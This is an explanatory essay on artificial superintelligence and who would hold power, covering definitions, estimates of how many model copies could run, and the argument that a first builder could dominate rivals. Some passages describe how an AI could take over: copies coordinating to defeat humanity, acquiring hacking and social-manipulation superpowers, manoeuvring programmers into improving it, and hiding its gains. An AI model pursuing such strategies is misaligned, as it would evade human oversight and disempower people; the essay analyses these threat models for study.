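# Artificial superintelligence and what it would mean for power

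## What superintelligence means and what is meant by power

Artificial superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built such a system, but some companies are openly trying to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists among them Meta, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is superintelligence. People who think these efforts may succeed disagree about who would end up in charge afterwards. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "superintelligence" to mean quite different machines.

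### Narrow systems, AGI and superintelligence

A chess engine such as Stockfish can beat every grandmaster but can only play chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was likewise superhuman only at the board game Go, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could by hand. Each of these systems is superhuman in a single domain, so none of them is a superintelligence.

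Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a capable human, though researchers set the threshold at slightly different levels. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, set it at the performance of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is easy to misplace because AI abilities are uneven. Current models already beat people at many tasks but lack a person's generality, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. It would still be an AGI rather than a superintelligence as long as capable people could beat it at many of the others.

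A superintelligence would be stranger than a very clever person because it would be software. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training takes an enormous amount of compute, or computing work, which is counted in arithmetic operations. After that, anyone with the parameters and enough hardware can run many copies of the model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a copy's speed can be measured in tokens per second. Genewein and colleagues note that a copy can inherit the original's memory state as well as its code. A company that wants a second brilliant engineer has to find one, but ten thousand copies of a model could start work tomorrow with the same accumulated experience.

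### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now covers any rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. For this loop to start, a system only has to surpass people at designing AI, which is less than Good's definition requires.

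In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most writers now start from this definition, which depends heavily on the word "greatly", though Bostrom put no number on it. Later writers have adjusted the range of domains. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic paper on a possible moratorium, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) keep "greatly exceeds" but confine it to "virtually all economically relevant domains". They concede that the field has no agreed definition and call theirs the least controversial. The narrower wording can matter a lot for questions of power, because generalship and diplomacy are not obviously "economically relevant", and a system could meet the definition while being mediocre at both.

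Bostrom's definition also leaves open how an intellect comes to be so much better than ours, and he distinguished three ways.

A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does, only much faster. A model that reasoned like a good structural engineer, but a thousand times faster, would get through a year of thinking in just under nine hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that the outside world would seem very slow to such a system. An hour-long test on a concrete beam would feel like six weeks of waiting.

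A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A hundred thousand copies of a competent programmer, each checking a different part of a country's banking software, might come close to this. How well this works depends on whether the task can be split into parts. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner.

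A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, however fast they think or however many work together. Bostrom compared its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals. A chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster could not write a legal contract, and neither could a million chimpanzees. A system that understood a whole national economy, firm by firm, the way a person understands a sentence would have a similar advantage over humans.

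Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two, so the distinction might not matter in the long run. It matters in the short run because the case for some is stronger than for others. Having a human-level model and more hardware leads fairly directly to speed and numbers, but not to quality.

Adding more minds may also speed up discovery less than it seems. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, one reader claimed from his own counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the organisation of science, which he said cannot absorb most of what scientists find. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that people like him had used up the easy experiments. These are forum comments and the counts were unpublished, so they are weak evidence of how far productivity fell. But the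 two explanations have different implications for a collective of AI copies. Copies that share what they learn at high bandwidth might avoid the organisational problem, but they would still face a shortage of easy discoveries.

### Attempts to measure it

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems separately on performance and breadth. It measures performance against skilled adults: "competent" is the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" means outperforming every human. It classes Stockfish and AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and defines artificial superintelligence as a system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

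Percentiles, though, cannot show how far a system exceeds the best human, because a system that outscores everyone by one point ranks the same as one that outscores everyone by a thousand.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids this problem by measuring AI against the differences between humans. It defines a superintelligence as a system that is better than the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. If the median professional scores 60 on a test and the best human scores 80, the system has to score 120, so a test with a maximum score of 100 couldn't show whether it qualifies.

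The threshold also depends heavily on how we measure the gap. Suppose the best programmer produces ten times as much as the median one. If we measure the gap as a difference in output, it is nine times the median, and the threshold is 28 times the median. If we measure it as a ratio, the threshold is 1,000 times the median, or 100 times the best programmer's output. I see no obvious way to settle which measure is right for skills like strategy or persuasion, which have no agreed units.

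Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organisations rather than individuals. Better tools make people more capable, and in the extreme case humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it, so they limit the human experts to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. Even with only 10,000 experts, that would be 100,000 person-years of work in about a year.

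Behind this sits a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the reward the agent can expect to collect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Genewein and colleagues use the score to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, which makes the exact position of any threshold less important than a large distance between AGI and superintelligence. They do not use it as a test, and nobody can compute K in general.

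*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes a statistical route. For each family of tasks, it divides the system's average lead over teams of experts by the uncertainty in that lead:

m = d / (s / √n)

where d is the average lead, s is how much the lead varies from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. A suggested pass mark is m = 2, roughly the usual 95 per cent standard of significance. The top level of the scale also demands sustained self-improvement and near-perfect scores on coordination and physical action.

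### A system that wins by a hair

Imagine a system that beats every human at every cognitive task, always by a hair. Its proofs are slightly better than the best mathematician's and its briefs slightly better than the best lawyer's. It runs as one copy, at human speed. The definitions disagree about it:

| Definition | Compared with | Margin required | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
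| Good | Any human | "Far" | No |
| Bostrom | Humans | "Greatly" | No |
| Morris and colleagues | Every human | Any | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | The best human | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | No |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Teams of experts | Statistically significant | Only if its lead holds against teams, and it passes the other tests |

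The statistical definition is more lenient on margin than it looks. If the average lead over expert teams is one point and the lead varies by ten points from task to task, 400 tasks are enough to reach m = 2. With enough tasks, any consistent lead will pass, because significance shows that a lead is real but is not a good measure of its size. "Superhuman" can be an even weaker standard, one that a system could meet while drawing nearly every game. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a "superhuman AGI" as one that outperforms a human player in at least one game, never loses to that player in any other, and never plays in a way experts judge below average.

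The hair's-breadth system deserves to be taken more seriously than a mere AGI. No human is the best lawyer and the best virologist at once, and Genewein and colleagues grant that even expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. More importantly, the verdicts in the table assume that the system runs as a single copy at human speed. A million copies running fifty times faster could plausibly count as a speed or collective superintelligence, even if no single copy became cleverer. The amount of hardware its owner has may therefore matter as much politically as the system's margin over humans.

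### The US government's use of the term

Since September 2026 the United States government has used "super intelligence" much more broadly, as its term for artificial intelligence. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on websites and in letters, reports and policy documents.

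The executive order takes its definition from an existing AI statute. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the statute covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives people have set and whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a real or virtual environment. Read literally, this definition includes chess engines and programs that recommend films.

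Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private parties. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make the term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. An official American document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about scheduling software, and readers can tell only from its contents whether it concerns machines that greatly exceed the best humans.

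### Power, decisive strategic advantage and singletons

Power is the ability to get one's way against resistance, a definition close to the sociologist Max Weber's. Money and goodwill often accompany power but are distinct from it. A company whose AI designs a drug that everybody wants will earn both, but it exercises power only when somebody objects to what it wants. A system that reliably does what its operators ask adds to their power and has none of its own, however intelligent it is. Two people can therefore agree about how capable a superintelligence would be and still disagree about who would hold power.

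Bostrom uses two terms for the extreme cases. A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

A decisive strategic advantage is about what one actor could do, whereas a singleton exists only when a single agency actually makes decisions for the world at the highest level. Either can occur without the other. A state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, decline to use it, and lose it when its rivals catch up. States might also form a singleton by treaty, even though none of them could ever have conquered the rest. Bostrom counted a democratic world government as a singleton, along with a global tyranny and a single dominant AI.

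Most political struggles are over far less than either. A faction that seizes one country gains a great deal of power over the people who live there, even if it has no prospect of dominating any other country.

### Four answers and three doctrines

There are four main answers to the question of who would hold power if a superintelligence existed:

1. The first state or company to build it would turn its head start into dominance over all its rivals.
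2. A few people in control of it would use it to rule everyone else, beginning with their own country.
3. The superintelligence itself would hold the power, because nobody could make it obey.
4. No single party would hold it, because others would have comparable systems or other means of resisting.

Amadori and colleagues instead sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think automated AI research will widen its lead until nobody can catch up, and the same systems will produce new weapons, so the leader can then easily disarm its opponents. This is the head-start answer with an explanation of how the lead becomes decisive. Adherents also assume that the operators keep control of their systems.

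Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely share those expectations about the pace and extent of AI progress but reject the assumption about control. They expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, either in a sudden takeover or by handing over one function after another, and to end up extinct or permanently disempowered. This fits the answer that the system itself holds power. Despite the doctrine's name, that answer doesn't require extinction, since a machine could hold all the power and leave people alive.

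The replacement doctrine covers a more varied group, who expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the existing economic and geopolitical order. They don't expect AI to produce a weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others, or to cause human extinction. Of the three groups, they come closest to saying that power will stay divided, but their reason is that they doubt AI will be so transformative. None of the three doctrines clearly fits someone who accepts that superintelligence is coming but still expects divided power, either because several rivals will build it at about the same time or because nuclear weapons will continue to deter.

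Amadori and colleagues also have no separate doctrine for rule by a few people. They list extreme concentration of power among the risks under the replacement doctrine, and under dominance they note that a state that wins the race may not stay stable internally. Yet a small group with a controllable superintelligence might take over its own country whether or not that country led the world. They acknowledge that the boundaries between doctrines are not strict and that many experts hedge across them. Their scheme is clearest about how far AI will progress and whether humans can control it, and less helpful on how power would be distributed among humans if they could.

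## How many copies could run, and how fast

Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough hardware to run a great many copies at once and can use them as a workforce immediately. A rough estimate of how many requires only the amount of text the model trained on and how long the training took.

### Copies from the training cluster

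A language model does about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it uses to process a token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, therefore puts the basic computation needed to run a model at 2N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters. These are the parameters the model uses for a given token, which in many models are only some of the total.

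Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. For a model with N parameters, predicting the next token takes 2N operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

If training lasted T seconds, the cluster performed 6ND/T operations a second. Dividing that by 2N gives the number of tokens the same cluster could produce each second by running the model:

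(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

If the training text and training time are fixed, a model's size doesn't affect how many copies its training hardware can run. A model ten times larger needs ten times as much hardware to train, but each copy also needs ten times as much to run.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its cluster can then produce about 5.2 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses a human thinking speed of around 380 words a minute, which is a little over eight tokens a second. If we round that up to ten, the cluster could run about 520,000 copies at human speed, or about 10,000 at fifty times human speed. Running around the clock, 520,000 copies would work as many hours as more than 1.5 million people working eight-hour days.

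A thief who stole the parameters but had only a hundredth of the cluster could run about 5,200 copies.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that hardware runs a model as efficiently as it trains one, but running is usually less efficient. During training the whole text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, and the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token. Epoch AI calculated that for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, each fetch takes about 0.9 milliseconds on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, during which much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle. Operators reduce this waste by serving many conversations with each fetch. In Epoch AI's simplest calculation, the rack's output keeps rising until it serves about 870 conversations at once.

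Each conversation also needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text the model has to keep in view. This can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's stock of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main AI chips at the end of 2025, could generate with a model like Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate 500 million, or one-fortieth as much. A similar fall in the worked example would leave about 13,000 human-speed copies instead of 520,000. Software agents that work through large bodies of code are closer to the 128,000-token case.

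Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, most of which the user never sees. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers. A person thinking at ten tokens a second gets through only 36,000 in that time. On tasks like these, the 520,000 copies would therefore do the work of between 19,000 and 190,000 people.

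For the same reason, a copy's speed in tokens can be a poor guide to how soon it finishes a task. At 40 tokens a second, four times the human pace, a model that used as many tokens as GPT-5 would need between 42 minutes and seven hours for the one-hour task. Other kinds of work can take a model fewer tokens than a person, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate with far fewer than a human translator would think through.

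The formula underestimates the number of copies because the 6ND rule covers only the stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. It omits reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. If reinforcement learning used as much computing as the earlier stage, and both had to fit within the same 100 days, the cluster would have to be twice as powerful as the formula implies, and could run twice as many copies.

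### Estimates from 100,000 workers to 300 million

The largest estimate here comes from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes). He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the computing used for training could run around 300 million copies for a year.

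Karnofsky's estimate follows the same reasoning as the worked example, but with far more generous inputs. The 15-trillion-token run in that example yields only about 140,000 years of human-speed thinking, about 2,000 times less than his estimate. He had in mind a system built around 2036, with a training run much larger than any that companies were attempting when he wrote.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was handling about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At 240,000 tokens per person per working day, that would be the output of 80 million people. If GPT-5 needs as many tokens for a day's work as the software tasks suggest, the estimate falls to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also divided OpenAI's computing power by a common guess at that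 of a human brain, and got about 100,000. All of these estimates are for the same chips, and they count only work that GPT-5 could already do.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates, as a best guess, that a leading company will devote 6 per cent of its computing power to automated research. That share would run 300,000 copies of its AI at 230 tokens a second each in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year.

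The forecast also implies that running copies faster can greatly reduce their total output. With 1,000 of the specialised chips it describes, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster setting makes each copy thirty times quicker but cuts total output to about a fifteenth, because spreading a model over more chips and serving fewer conversations at once wastes capacity. The figure of 10,000 copies at fifty times human speed therefore looks optimistic, since it is only right if an owner can run fewer copies at higher speed without losing total output.

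In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027.

The estimates are easier to compare if we convert them all into copies that think at ten tokens a second, day and night:

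| Estimate | Hardware | As stated | Human-speed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | The training cluster | 5.2 million tokens a second | 520,000 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 7 million workers on eight-hour days | About 2.3 million |
| AI 2027 | 6 per cent of a leading company's computing, early 2027 | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second | About 7 million |
| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Tens to hundreds of millions |
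| Cold Takes | The computing for a training run of about 2036 | Several hundred million copies for a year | About 300 million |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in date and hardware. In its analysis of the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4 times a year, which would multiply any of these numbers by nearly forty in three years. Companies may use some of that growth for larger models or longer reasoning instead of more copies.

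### What companies already run

The largest deployments with published numbers are much smaller than these estimates. Aditya Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. Each agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that none of the work the company measured was fully autonomous.

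The number of agents doesn't measure how much thinking they do, since an agent waiting for a test to finish still counts. Running time is a little more informative. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

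The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they can, produced by about 10,000 agents running at the same time. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens.

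If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 41 tokens a second, four times the human pace of ten. This is a rough average, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through and other groups were working on it too. One person thinking at the human pace would need about 400 years without sleep to get through 130 billion tokens. By November 2026 many people saw the result as credible, but it had not been formally recognized, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

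The reported price of 15 million dollars is uncertain. OpenAI's executives told reporters only that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. But those tokens covered every problem the agents attempted, and the agents ran on a more capable model whose costs OpenAI has not published. At Astra's price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost 6.5 million dollars. Business Today, citing the Guardian, later reported that the effort involved 15 million dollars, the same figure as Willison's.

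Even at 15 million dollars, the project cost less than many companies spend on a single office building. The scarce resource was the model, which nobody outside OpenAI could pay to use.

### Why copies are not like staff

A developer can reassign copies as quickly as it can start them. Nearly 100 OpenAI agents spent about 50 hours solving a problem related to Navier–Stokes, about fluids without viscosity. The company then concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the project, OpenAI switched its agents to that version, whereas no employer can replace its whole human staff with better-trained versions of themselves partway through a job.

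Every copy also starts with the same skill. The best human tax lawyer can see only so many clients, and everyone else has to use someone less skilled. If one copy of a model is the best tax lawyer in the world, all of them are. *Superintelligence 5*, the summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that owners could edit digital minds easily, and that some kinds of digital mind could share memories. Another possible benefit it lists is that copies of one mind may have the same goals. An owner would then have fewer factions to manage, provided the copies' goals matched the owner's.

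When one copy learns something while working, it doesn't usually change the parameters that other copies run on, so someone has to pass the lesson on through notes or by training the model again. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and add them to the instructions for others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

Copies are convenient because they are alike, but this also makes their mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a reviewer has an even chance of missing a flaw in a bridge design. If ten reviewers make their errors independently, the chance that all of them miss it is about one in a thousand, but if ten copies share the same blind spot, the chance stays at one half. In practice copies would fall somewhere in between, since chance and different instructions lead them to work differently. OpenAI encouraged its groups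 to try different approaches, and even told some to prove that the equations always behave and others to prove that they can break down.

More copies are also harder to coordinate. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so they can't all talk to one another. The agents on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 for each member of a group of 10,000. An agent that tried to read them all would have had little time for mathematics. OpenAI had agents communicate only within their own group, with summaries passed between groups, much as a large company uses departments and managers. Copies can read faster than managers and have no careers to protect, so they may do this better than people, but they would still have to decide what is worth passing on.

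### Amdahl's law

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, of which nine go on thinking, analysis and writing, and one goes on laboratory work that nobody can shorten. An infinitely fast thinker would cut the first nine years to nothing and the project would still take a year. The whole could never go more than ten times faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, and the rule now bears his name:

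speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that can go faster and s is how much faster it goes. In the drug project p is 0.9. Thinking fifty times faster makes the project about 8.5 times faster, so it takes 14 months. Thinking a million times faster is a much greater engineering feat, but it only shortens the project to 12 months.

Amdahl was writing about computers with many processors, but his law limits the gain from running more copies as well as the gain from running them faster. If a tenth of the work on a proof consists of steps that each depend on the one before, adding copies can't get the proof done more than ten times faster. Faster copies can still speed up those steps, which is one reason an owner might accept the lower total output that comes with speed.

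AI companies are already running into limits of this kind. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, looked at Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this didn't mean eight times the research. METR concluded that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had still more than doubled what a researcher could get done. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

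Faster thinking would not shorten some delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays Anthropic's examples: no intelligence can learn what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed, or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows.

The law can mislead because the share of work it treats as fixed can shrink. A better chemist might need three experiments where an average one needs thirty, which would shorten the year of laboratory work. The law also applies to only one project at a time. An owner with half a million copies and enough laboratories could run hundreds of drug projects at once, each taking a year. Projects that need factories or robots would be limited by the supply of those in the same way.

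### Speed and number as substitutes for quality

Running more copies, or faster ones, can substitute for better thinking on some tasks. This works best when each copy has at least a small chance of success and someone can recognise success. If each attempt at a proof had a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, 520,000 independent attempts would produce at least one working proof more than 99 per cent of the time. Mathematics suits this approach because software can check the result. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. That result may reflect better thinking as well as more of it.

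A peace offer or a business strategy has no such checker. A thousand copies could draft a thousand strategies overnight, but a person or model would still have to choose one, and the choice would be only as good as the chooser's judgement. If no copy can have the necessary idea, more copies won't help. A fast copy can do the equivalent of fifty years' work on a problem in one year, but only if it can reason coherently for that long without building on its own mistakes.

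AI 2027's forecast relies heavily on the quality of the models. It projects that total output in tokens will rise less than fourfold between the first and last quarters of 2027, while the speed-up in AI research will rise from 4 times to 2,000 times, mostly because the models become so much better. These figures are assumptions, but even people who expect very rapid progress don't expect it to come from running more copies alone.

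Karnofsky argues that AIs may not need more than human ability to win a contest for power. His several hundred million copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and he thinks that many copies with ordinary human skills could defeat humanity if they coordinated. The argument depends heavily on how many copies the hardware can run. The 520,000 copies in the worked example would be about a quarter of the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. A workforce of that size could make a company very rich, but if the copies were no cleverer than people, it is hard to see how they could overpower a large state by numbers alone.

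## The view that the first to build it could dominate all rivals

People who expect the first builder of a superintelligence to dominate the world don't think it would win by setting hundreds of thousands of ordinary minds against everybody else. They expect the builder to use its copies to make better AI, and to use the better AI to make weapons and factories. Their argument is a chain of four claims:

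1. One developer, a state or a company, reaches superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its lead then grows, because its AI does the research that improves AI.
3. The system produces weapons and industry that rivals cannot match.
4. The holder can then disarm or coerce those rivals at low cost to itself.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is less certain than any single claim. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the conclusion only a 41 per cent chance, though that is still alarmingly high for world domination.

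*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on rival pictures of the future of AI, describes the strategy that follows from the argument. A developer races to build the first self-improving AGI, hoping that it will improve fast enough to cripple rivals who are only slightly behind. The developer can't be sure it will, because nobody can know the rate of improvement in advance.

### Why a short lead might be enough

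Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence*. He argued that the outcome depends on the length of the "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to AI far more capable than all of humanity combined. If it lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome.

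He summed up what sets the speed in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave neither one units, so nobody can use the formula to predict a date. He used it to explain the importance of the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Until then, progress depends on human researchers, whom rivals also have. After the crossover, the intelligence explosion that Good described can begin, unless each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

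A leader could win even if a rival had already begun its takeoff. In Bostrom's example, a project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

Followers usually catch up by copying. Bostrom thought this would work less well against a leader that was far ahead, because the followers might no longer understand what it was doing. He also pointed out that an AI workforce has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe. These are good reasons to expect ideas to leak more slowly, but they apply less to theft of the system itself, since a thief can run a stolen model without understanding it. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarised this part of Bostrom's book for a reading group. One reader asked why a government that could see the leader's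 code wouldn't run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, and that a rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost.

If a company builds superintelligence first, its government may take control of it, so the company's success might only determine which state gains the advantage. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US government decided what to do with the bomb. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's summary, thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

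### Bostrom's six superpowers

A lead in AI gives its holder power only if the AI can do things that matter in a conflict. Bostrom thought IQ scores and chess ratings useless for judging this, and instead listed six strategically important tasks. A system that is good enough at one of them has the corresponding "superpower":

| Superpower | Skills involved | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on cognition | A more intelligent system |
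| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Success against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Psychological modelling, persuasion | Human recruits, influence over states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance |
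| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Money for hardware, services and influence |

According to *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the next chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A system that could beat any single team of hackers wouldn't qualify if all the world's security engineers together could keep it out. This definition makes it easy to accept that a system with all six superpowers could overpower everyone else, but it is much harder to say whether any real system would have them.

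Bostrom argued that a system might need only one superpower to acquire the rest, and that the best one to start with is intelligence amplification. An AI that was brilliant at designing AI but bad at politics could write itself a component for modelling what politicians want, test it and keep the versions that worked. A system with only the strategizing superpower would have to take a longer route, perhaps by manoeuvring human programmers into working to improve it.

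He was less sure of this than the table might suggest, and said it was unclear whether a system with some of the superpowers could remain unable to acquire the others for long. A huge collective of human-like minds, for instance, might be enormously productive but have no special gift for strategy. Some skills are also easier for a system to practise than others. It can test new code in seconds, but it may have to try to persuade a real parliament to find out whether it can.

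A commenter on Grace's summary made a similar objection, using the example of a hedge fund that secretly builds a self-improving AI. The AI becomes superhuman at trading and hacking, competitors notice the fund's profits, and insider-trading investigators arrive before the AI has learned to influence politicians or build robots. An AI with uneven abilities might well reveal itself this way, through the ability it acquires first, though the story is only a guess and a better strategist would hide its profits.

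### Defeating a nuclear-armed rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this kind of argument to war in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive because it might be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. He predicts that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years by opponents with superhuman hacking and billions of drones.

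Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty for this view. A nuclear-armed state normally deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked first. Aschenbrenner claims that the leader's advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", and that it could destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties. He argues that better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

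Mass production might matter so much because even unreliable interceptors could stop a large attack if there were enough of them. Suppose a rival launches 1,000 warheads, and each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target. With ten interceptors for each warhead, about one warhead gets through on average. With twenty, the chance that any get through is about one in a thousand.

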